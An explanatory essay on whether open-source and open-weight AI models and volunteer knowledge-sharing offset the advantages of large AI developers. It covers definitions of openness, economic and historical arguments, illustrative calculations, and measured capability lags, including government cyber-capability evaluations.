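# Open-source AI and volunteer knowledge-sharing as a counterweight to concentrated AI capability

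## Open-source AI, open weights and the advantages large developers hold

Open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. Its developer publishes enough of the code, parameters and information about the training data for others to build a substantially similar system. Few well-known models qualify. Most models that companies call open source are open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and change the trained model, but the developer withholds the training data and usually the training code. The best-known commercial systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, are closed. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw that use.

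A small number of companies train the strongest models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Such costs favour capability concentration, in which a few organisations can do things with AI that others cannot. But much AI work is freely available. Volunteers answer questions and write tutorials, programmers publish tools, and some companies give away models that were expensive to train. How far this offsets the advantage of the leading developers depends on what each release includes and who has the means to use it.

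### What a model consists of and what it takes to run one

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them to text. The weights hold "the encoded knowledge the model learned during training", as PBS puts it in an explainer on open and closed AI. Someone who has the weights can alter the model without repeating that training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to make a general model better at, say, legal drafting or a minority language. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer binary digits, which saves memory but often loses some accuracy. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only those outputs, so it can also work with a closed model.

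Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates the hardware needed to run a large open-weight model. It has about 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill some 5.6 terabytes, but Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights at 4 bits, so the download is about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded it onto a single server with eight data-centre processors, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. The weights took up about 191 gibibytes on each processor, and the working memory for one very long document raised that to 205. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model, only 104 billion weights are active for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). This reduces computation but not memory use, because different tokens use different parts of the model and all of those parts have to be in memory.

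AMD was checking that the model would load and answer correctly, and made no claims about speed. For production use, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more processors, according to Northflank, a company that sells hosting. Hobbyists look for cheaper options. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a guide on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, proposes using second-hand servers with ordinary memory instead of the cluster costing over $100,000 that people usually assume they need. Smaller models run on a good home computer, but people who are free to download the largest ones may not be able to run them.

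### The degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully published models. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. Four levels of access matter most for the balance between large developers and everyone else.

| Degree | What outsiders get | What they can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service access only | An app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Send requests on the developer's terms | Midjourney v7, Claude 4, GPT-5 |
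| Downloadable weights | The weights and the code to run them | Run, copy, fine-tune and quantise the model on their own hardware | Llama 4 |
| Weights with code | Some or all of the training method as well | Study the method and repeat it with other data | DeepSeek R1, in part |
| Full release with data information | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed account of it | Build a substantially equivalent model, given the computing power | OLMo, Pythia |

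The sharpest distinction is between the first two rows. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include several models and filters, so a user cannot tell what produced an answer. The paper defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

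The categories further down the table are harder to separate. Bengio and colleagues class DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as simply open-weight. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that its developer also published its training methods, but not its training data.

The fourth row comes close to the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, developers must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a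 substantially equivalent system. Developers need not publish data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, but they must describe where the data came from and how they selected and processed it.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* records that when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, has public weights, code and data, but its licence restricts their use. It would probably pass with a different licence.

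### The dispute over "openwashing"

Critics call it openwashing when a company markets a partial or restricted release as open source. Meta's Llama models are the usual example, because Meta limits their use and publishes the code to run them but not the code used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, models with an open-source licence may be exempt from some reporting and oversight duties, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) names this exemption as one of the incentives for openwashing. The Open Source Initiative therefore wants a pass-or-fail threshold for open-source AI, but many researchers, including Smith and colleagues, describe openness as a spectrum.

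Others think the threshold is too low. The security expert Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the definition allows secret training data. He argues that a neural network's training data are its source code, because they are how the model gets programmed. The Open Source Initiative replies that researchers do not necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model. It adds that requiring all of the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche that excludes medicine, for instance.

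Schneier has the stronger argument about auditing, since outsiders cannot check data they cannot see. Access to training data matters less to the competition between large and small developers, because rebuilding a leading model from its data would cost roughly what the original cost, and hardly anyone outside the large companies could pay. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, found this view among members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member called the source of a large model "economically useless" next to its weights. Licence terms also matter less than they appear to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers can seldom enforce restrictions on weights that people have already downloaded, so access to the weights matters more than the licence.

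The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people who have only a model's weights can run it or train it a little further, but cannot see how it works or rework it as programmers rework open software. Weights alone are also not enough to build the next model, which is where large developers' other advantages matter.

### What large developers have, and what publication can pass on

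The leading companies have private data, records of how people use their products, large expert staffs, unreleased models, and more computing power than anyone else.

Publishing techniques such as quantisation can reduce the computing power a task requires, and sharing a model spares its users the original training, but publication cannot transfer computing power itself. Research that Lee and colleagues review found that even the most open releases do not spread the ability to do AI research and development, because that still takes hardware on the scale of a data centre. One forum member made a similar point from experience, saying that individuals could once improve a program that distinguished cats from dogs, but can no longer build a good AI model "in a garage or a small university lab".

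Other developers cannot obtain private data unless the owner releases them, although distillation can transfer some of what a model learned from them. Usage records are even harder to obtain. A company with a popular chatbot sees which answers people accept, correct or abandon, and can train on that information. Members of r/LocalLLaMA thought the data OpenAI gathers through ChatGPT surpassed anything available to the makers of open models. The privacy of running open-weight models locally attracts users, but it widens this gap because the developers never receive the conversations as feedback.

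Published work transfers expertise better than it transfers the other advantages large developers hold. A paper, a tutorial or a well-documented program can give a newcomer a method that took a paid team a long time to find. It conveys less of the judgement needed to run a very large project, and it does not supply the people to run one. Publication by others gives no access to a developer's unreleased models. Outsiders cannot distil these models either, because distillation requires a model's outputs, which they do not have.

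Published knowledge narrows differences in know-how but leaves differences in resources mostly unchanged. Released weights go further by passing on the result of a company's spending, but only once, at release.

### Who does the sharing

Freely available AI comes from at least three sources with different resources and motives, though people often credit all of it to a single "open-source community."

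Volunteers explain how to install models, compare quantised versions and report where much-praised releases fall short. Their answers, tutorials, write-ups and code form a knowledge commons that anyone can use. On r/LocalLLaMA alone, Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Taking part requires little beyond time. However, a tutorial does not produce a strong model, and much of this advice would be useless if someone else had not released one.

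Organised communities build software and, less often, models. Some consist mainly of volunteers, while others, like the Allen Institute for AI, the American nonprofit that develops OLMo, have grants and salaried researchers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) maps 14 open language model projects, whose participants face several competing definitions of openness. Smith and colleagues observe that the fully open models of academic and nonprofit groups usually get less attention and use than those of large companies.

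Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published model weights, and firms that mainly sell closed models sometimes do too, as Google does with its Gemma family. Companies do this for commercial reasons, such as drawing outside developers to their technology or giving away what a rival charges for, and they may stop if their strategy changes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-1, its first language model, openly and GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI then kept its language models closed until August 2025, when it published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss.

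Companies play a larger part among these contributors as models become more capable. In *The role of Big Tech in open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2025) sorted the models in a European index of open AI by origin. Nearly a third came from academic groups and more than a quarter from the largest American and Chinese technology firms. Among the newest models, the academic share was smaller and the big firms' share was larger. The index counts models regardless of their quality or number of users, so it probably understates the importance of companies. A high score for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is therefore evidence of what a well-funded company can do and choose to give away, but weak evidence of what volunteers can do.

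### What counts as a counterweight

Free knowledge can make many people better off without weakening the leading developers. A tutorial on writing better requests to ChatGPT helps its readers and brings OpenAI more business. Open software can even strengthen the company behind it. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that began at Meta, and argue that control of such a platform lets its owner shape the field's methods and benchmarks. A counterweight has to reduce the leading developers' practical advantage, and it can do so in three ways.

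Volunteer knowledge-sharing can shorten the lag between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it, which is now months rather than years. Publishing a useful method is not enough, because the leading developers can read it too, and if it speeds everyone up equally, the lag stays the same.

Open weights can lower the cost of access. When a model's weights are public, any firm with the hardware can offer it as a service, so the original developer no longer sets the price alone. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that this was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The weights did not become public until early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot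 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A low price for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that openness lowered it.

Running a model at home does not always save money either. One r/LocalLLaMA member calculated that generating 8 billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest paid service. But another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it worked out cheaper than paying OpenAI. The $20 figure leaves out the cost of the machine, and both calculations predate 2025's price changes.

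Finally, it can let people act without a large developer's permission. Forum members described workflows that broke when a company changed its service without notice, and one needed a local model for use in therapy, to keep patients' information private. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker decides later. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but nobody can recall the ones already on other people's machines, which is also why people disagree about open weights and misuse. But people who have downloaded a model still rely on a company to publish the next one and, if the model is large, on another company to rent them the hardware.

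## Theoretical arguments on whether sharing disperses power

The idea that volunteers can offset the advantages of large companies comes from free software. By about 2000, loosely organised programmers had produced Linux, an operating system that competed with Microsoft's Windows, and Apache, the leading program for serving web pages. People who explained this success argued that similar successes were likely in other fields. How well their arguments apply to AI depends largely on how much of the work needs expensive machines.

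### Peer production and its conditions

Companies assign work through managers, and markets assign it through prices. Yochai Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, argues that both methods lose information because talent, interest and energy are hard to measure or write into a contract. He describes an alternative, commons-based peer production, in which people choose their own tasks from work open to everyone. He adds that the benefits to a project grow faster than its pool of people and material, because people differ so much in what they do well.

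Such a project has to be modular, so that people can work on its parts separately. The parts must be small enough for someone to finish in a few spare hours, and combining them must take little effort. Benkler thinks motivation is a trivial problem when these conditions are met, because with enough people connected, even weak motives such as enjoyment or reputation will bring in the contributions.

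Benkler's argument also assumes cheap equipment. He wrote when computing prices were falling fast, which left human skill as the scarce input, and peer production is good at allocating skill. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that only a handful of firms and states have the processor clusters needed to train a large model. A training run is also hard to divide into pieces for volunteers. If Benkler is right, volunteers should do well at tutorials, tools and testing, but badly at training the strongest models. Addy Osmani, a colleague of the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, describes a similar pattern among developers. Almost none of Osmani's co-workers adjust model weights, but they constantly rewrite the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and files.

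AI may also undermine the condition that contributions be easy to combine. A contribution takes almost no effort to produce with AI tools, but someone still has to check it. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the resulting flood of poor submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a website with requests. For open-source maintainers, the flood consists of worthless code changes and vulnerability reports.

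### The claim that many reviewers find the bugs

The programmer Eric Raymond made a narrower argument, about quality, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. His slogan was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that testers use a program in different ways and have different skills, so each new tester may find a bug the others missed or easily understand one that baffled them. Testers report to a coordinator and seldom need to consult each other, which avoids most of the management work of a larger team. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that often one person finds a problem and someone else understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

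Raymond's main evidence was that Linux, a single and unusually popular project, had not collapsed under its undiscovered faults. Anyone could also inspect OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet uses, but the project had few resources, as became clear when a serious bug came to light in 2014. Haese and Peukert, who recall that episode in the online publication ProMarket, also describe a case that supports Raymond. When Microsoft built its Edge browser on Chromium, the open code behind Google's Chrome, many new contributors joined the project, and both reported vulnerabilities and patching rose sharply. But Chromium's code was already public, and the extra scrutiny came with a large company's arrival.

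The argument applies better to programs than to models. Outsiders can test an open-weight model in parallel and report its failures, but they cannot read its weights as a programmer reads code. Slater and Masiello (2023) point out in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* that everyone who built on Meta's LLaMA inherited the choices Meta had made in training it. Fine-tuning can cover up some faults of this kind, but removing them may take a new training run, so fixing a problem in a model may well be harder than finding it.

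### Free substitutes

A freely available open model limits what the developer of a closed one can charge. Customers will pay no more than the cost of running the open model, plus whatever the closed model's extra quality and avoiding the trouble of switching are worth to them. When many firms can host the same weights, competition should push the hosting price towards the cost of the hardware and electricity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that open models cost six times less to deploy than closed ones. According to an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, newcomers can also adapt an existing model for much less than it costs to create one. The essay recommends that governments treat decentralising AI power as a goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy.

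Free alternatives do not always make a market less concentrated. Slater and Masiello give the example of Firefox, an open-source browser that pushed its competitors to improve and gave consumers another choice, while the browser market stayed highly concentrated. O'Reilly thinks the ease of swapping one component for another matters more than licences in keeping a market open. On this view, a closed model is less of a threat if its customers can replace it quickly. In his account, Apache beat the web servers of Netscape and Microsoft because anyone could add an extension to it without asking permission. He sees a promising parallel in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets any AI application connect to any tool or data source.

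### Profit moves to another layer

Cheap models may make some other concentrated business more profitable. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky set out the reasoning in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software. Products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol, are complements, and when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains if its complements become commodities, which many suppliers sell at little profit. Microsoft let any manufacturer license its operating system, and competition among manufacturers lowered PC prices, which increased demand for the operating system. Spolsky explains corporate spending on open source in the same way. He argues that IBM funded it because IBM was becoming a consulting company, and clients who spend less on software can spend more on consultants.

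The complements of an AI model include processors, cloud hosting and the applications built on it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges for running them on its own cloud. A chipmaker such as AMD benefits when more people run free models, whoever made them. Sharing disperses profit only if the layer that gains has more competitors than the layer that became free. Applications could meet this condition because many firms can write them, but advanced processors and very large data centres do not meet it at present.

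Xu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why a developer might open up or hold back. An established developer sets a licence fee and a degree of openness. Another firm, the deployer, adapts the model for its users, and in the second period a rival developer offers a competing model. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes the rival's model cheaper to adopt. Meanwhile the deployer gains experience with the first model, which discourages it from switching. The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth:

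- If it is worth little, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave.
- If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though only partly, because the deployer's experience is now enough to keep it.

In the last case, a law requiring full openness can backfire. The developer can no longer hope to keep the deployer, so it raises the fee, and the deployer may do less with the model than before. The authors call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if experience with one model carries over to another.

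### Bostrom on openness and the race to advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was concerned with control over AI far more capable than today's. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he used openness to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He reasoned that if all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the leader, and a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

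Bostrom did not think this made openness safe. He imagined a control method that takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system works. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay, but one with close rivals might be overtaken by a less careful developer. A developer in a close race would also find it hard to accept a safety measure that made its system slower. The Chatham House essay cites Bostrom on the danger of monopoly, but he tentatively concluded that closer competition could increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

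Bostrom was unsure who would gain influence from openness. If hardware is the bottleneck, equal access to ideas favours those who are already wealthy, because they can buy more computing power. If the bottleneck is one last insight, openness favours small groups, who can add that insight to shared ideas without having to discover everything themselves. In 2017 Bostrom considered computing power fairly widely distributed, but this is no longer true of the largest clusters. The hardware scenario is therefore closer to present conditions, and it is less favourable to volunteers.

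Bostrom also noted that a developer's voluntary promise to share is not credible if the developer can stop publishing at the critical moment. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

### The case that open AI serves large companies

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2024) accept that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but deny that this threatens the dominant companies. Developing even a fully open model requires expensive computers, which independent projects usually rent from large technology companies, and offering a model to many users requires more computers. A company that leads an open project can also set the standards that everyone else builds to, and it gets the contributors' work for free.

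The paper's third argument is political. The loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the large companies it was supposed to challenge, and this observation prompted the paper. This is suggestive evidence at best, because a company may want an exemption to save money and still lose customers to open rivals.

Download figures support the claim about resources. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late May 2025 one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a comparable OLMo model had 29,000. Since Widder and colleagues wrote, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have also begun releasing strong weights. This has spread capability, but mainly among companies that were already well funded.

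The point about free labour is more open to dispute. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared activity before and after a new company began to contribute. Contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year, in both community-run and company-run projects. Companies may choose projects that are already growing. Even if they do cause the increase, a sponsor can still control a busy project's direction and keep its profits, which is what Widder and colleagues object to.

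*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that openness may help firms catch up by learning the technology, or may cement the power of the leading firms. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of machines. This cycle continues after each release, which puts firms trying to catch up at a disadvantage.

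### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can separate what shared knowledge changes from what it leaves alone. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a developer's output depends equally on its computing power and its knowledge:

output = √compute × √knowledge

Suppose a leader has 100 times the compute of a follower and 4 times the knowledge, and output grows with the square root of each. The leader's output is then 10 × 2 = 20 times the follower's. If all of the leader's knowledge becomes public, the knowledge factor falls from 2 to 1, and the leader's output is still 10 times as large because of its compute. The follower benefits by doubling its output, but it has nothing more to gain from the leader's publications.

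| Situation | Compute ratio | Knowledge ratio | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| A published method doubles both sides' knowledge | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| The leader's knowledge becomes fully public | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Full sharing, and the follower gets 4 times the compute | 25 | 1 | 5 |

Publishing what both sides already use does not change the ratio between their output, and neither does publishing a new method that helps both equally. In the second row, such a method raises each side's output to about 1.4 times its previous level, and the ratio stays at 20. Tan and colleagues warn that the tools, datasets, evaluations and fine-tuning techniques of open communities often benefit the laboratories that train closed models. Williams similarly complains that AI companies take training data from the public internet for almost nothing.

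Sharing narrows the gap more under different assumptions. Knowledge might consist of separate items, with one available to everyone and three more known only to the leader. One new public item then changes the knowledge ratio from 4 to 1 into 5 to 2, and the leader's advantage in output falls from 20 times to about 16, even though the leader has read the item as well. The equal weighting of compute and knowledge is also an assumption. If compute has an exponent of 0.2 and knowledge one of 0.8, the leader starts about 7.6 times ahead, and full sharing reduces that to about 2.5. Much of the disagreement between Benkler's followers and Widder and colleagues is about how far skill can substitute for hardware, which these weights represent.

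The formula describes how models are made, a step followers can skip if they have released weights. With the leader's best weights, a follower would immediately match the quality of the leader's answers. It would still have only a hundredth of the leader's hardware, so it could run far fewer copies of the model.

### The public-AI reply

Supporters of public AI accept most of the criticism and conclude that governments should supply what volunteers lack. Tan and colleagues call model weights "inert" until someone pays to run, adapt and host them. They want public money to fund this work as well as the original training, and they want researchers and communities outside the large companies to have access. National laboratories, universities and nonprofits would maintain the models, and private firms would make commitments on openness and safety.

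BLOOM is an early example of combining researchers' skills with state computing resources. More than 1,000 researchers collaborated on the model and trained it in 117 days on a French public supercomputer, using a grant that Slater and Masiello value at about €3 million. Leading models now cost far more. Current AI, a public-private partnership that grew out of the 2025 Paris AI summit, is building an AI product entirely from open-source components. O'Reilly puts its funding at roughly $400 million so far, out of $2.5 billion that the French government, companies and foundations have committed over five years. Spread evenly, the full sum would be $500 million a year. At the cost per leading model that Bengio and colleagues give, this is enough to take part in developing such models but hardly enough to overtake other developers.

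In the calculation above, public computing power is the only measure that reduces the ratio below 10. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public technology projects can be slow, and that the interests they are meant to check may capture them. In response, they cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but not that they usually do.

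They also concede that Meta and similar companies would benefit if the public paid for running open models, because more of the value would go to applications. In Xu and colleagues' model, subsidising each use of an AI model can even lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and to publish less. That result concerns payments to a developer's customers, so it does not apply directly to a public data centre. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has published a chapter on public AI that calls for conditions on the money, such as open licences and public governance, and for stronger antitrust enforcement.

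### Why a lag in months can mislead

A lag of a few months sounds small, but its importance depends on how fast the leaders are moving.

Suppose that capability doubles every D months. An open-weight model that is L months behind can do what the best closed model could do L months ago. Since then the closed models have doubled their capability L/D times, so the leader's advantage is

ratio = 2^(L/D)

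If followers are 3 months behind the leader and capability doubles every 6 months, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as they are. If the doubling time falls to 3 months, the same lag makes the leader twice as capable. If the lag and the doubling time both fall from 6 months to 3, the followers appear to have closed half the gap, but the leader is still twice as capable.

These doubling times are also illustrative. The formula needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete. It does not work with a test score capped at 100%, where the two sides may draw level only because both have reached the maximum.

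### When rank matters and when a level is enough

Whether a twofold advantage matters depends on the use. Slater and Masiello distinguish markets in which customers want the best available model from those in which any model above some threshold will do, and firms compete on other things, such as marketing. A library that wants its leaflets in another language needs a translation good enough to print, and loses nothing if a bank has a better translator. But when two investment funds trade on the same news, the faster and more accurate one takes the profit, and a free model that improves both doesn't change which one is ahead.

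To patch their own software, owners seem to need a model that is capable enough for the task, even if others have stronger ones. The model must be able to find the flaws in the code and write repairs that work, and someone with a stronger model cannot exploit a flaw that has been fixed. For publicly known flaws, this level of capability is nearly all that matters, provided that the owner installs the repair in time.

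The relative strength of the owner's and attacker's models matters when a program has flaws that nobody has found yet. Suppose that a program has ten such flaws. The owner's model finds eight, and an attacker's stronger model finds the same eight and one more. After the owner repairs the eight, the attacker can still use the ninth to build an exploit, a working program or input that turns the flaw into unauthorised access. If the owner's model found all ten and the owner repaired them, the attacker's stronger model would give no advantage against that version of the program. The attacker would regain an advantage after the next update if the new code contained new flaws and the attacker found them first.

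## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag in different ways. They are based only on test scores, so they leave out much that affects the balance between large developers and everyone else, including the cost of running a model.

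### How to compute a lag

Comparing models from different years requires a common scale, but no single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) provides one for long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all models with one fixed benchmark, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. Strong models get nearly everything right on an old test, and weak ones get nearly everything wrong on a new one. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists eight versions of its main index between June and November 2026 in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores from those two months are not comparable.

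The company has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The simplest version of the method appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

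P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The scores of two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to calculate lags from May 2024 to December 2026. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the calculation goes as follows:

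1. Take the day on which the weights became public, 4 November 2026.
2. Look up the model's score, 337.
3. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least 337. This was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.
4. Count the days between the two releases. The answer is 64.

That is the lag at release. When Raschka published the calculation on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it had been out for 29 days, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. Ergo's weights had been out for two days, so its lag at release was 175 days.

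An open-weight model's lag behind closed models is shortest on the day of its release and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every 90 days and is always 60 days behind at release. The lag then climbs from 60 to 150 days between releases and averages 105, but measurements taken only on release days would give 60.

The releases that Raschka singles out show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Past lags also do not predict how long open developers will take to catch up with the current leader. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December, and its lead over open-weight models cannot be measured until one of them matches that score.

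### The average lag in general capability

The research group Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. To measure the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

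The size of the lag depends heavily on the words "clearly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

The average gap was 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still held in early 2026, closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

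Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a smaller lag of about 4.4 months, estimated from METR's data. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the formula in the previous section gives a ratio of 1.74. Mozilla also reported that the gap on Epoch's index was down to 5 points on 1 September. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, but it took the underlying measurements from others.

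The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's studies, reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### The lag in cyberattack skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it released its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

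The first part consisted of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical without much security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

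For the second part, AISI used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber capability.

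AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network suggests a lag of more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the network results because they come from fewer tests, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

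The open-weight models were much cheaper at advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

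AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so these figures are not what it paid. It made no special effort to get the best out of the models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results apply only to cyber skills.

AISI thinks the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models a short time to prepare before attackers have the same capability without safeguards. But AISI warns that the figure may not hold, because closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open-weight models in the study had caught up only with models from before that improvement.

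Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The agencies also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome. The strongest American models built exploits that took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

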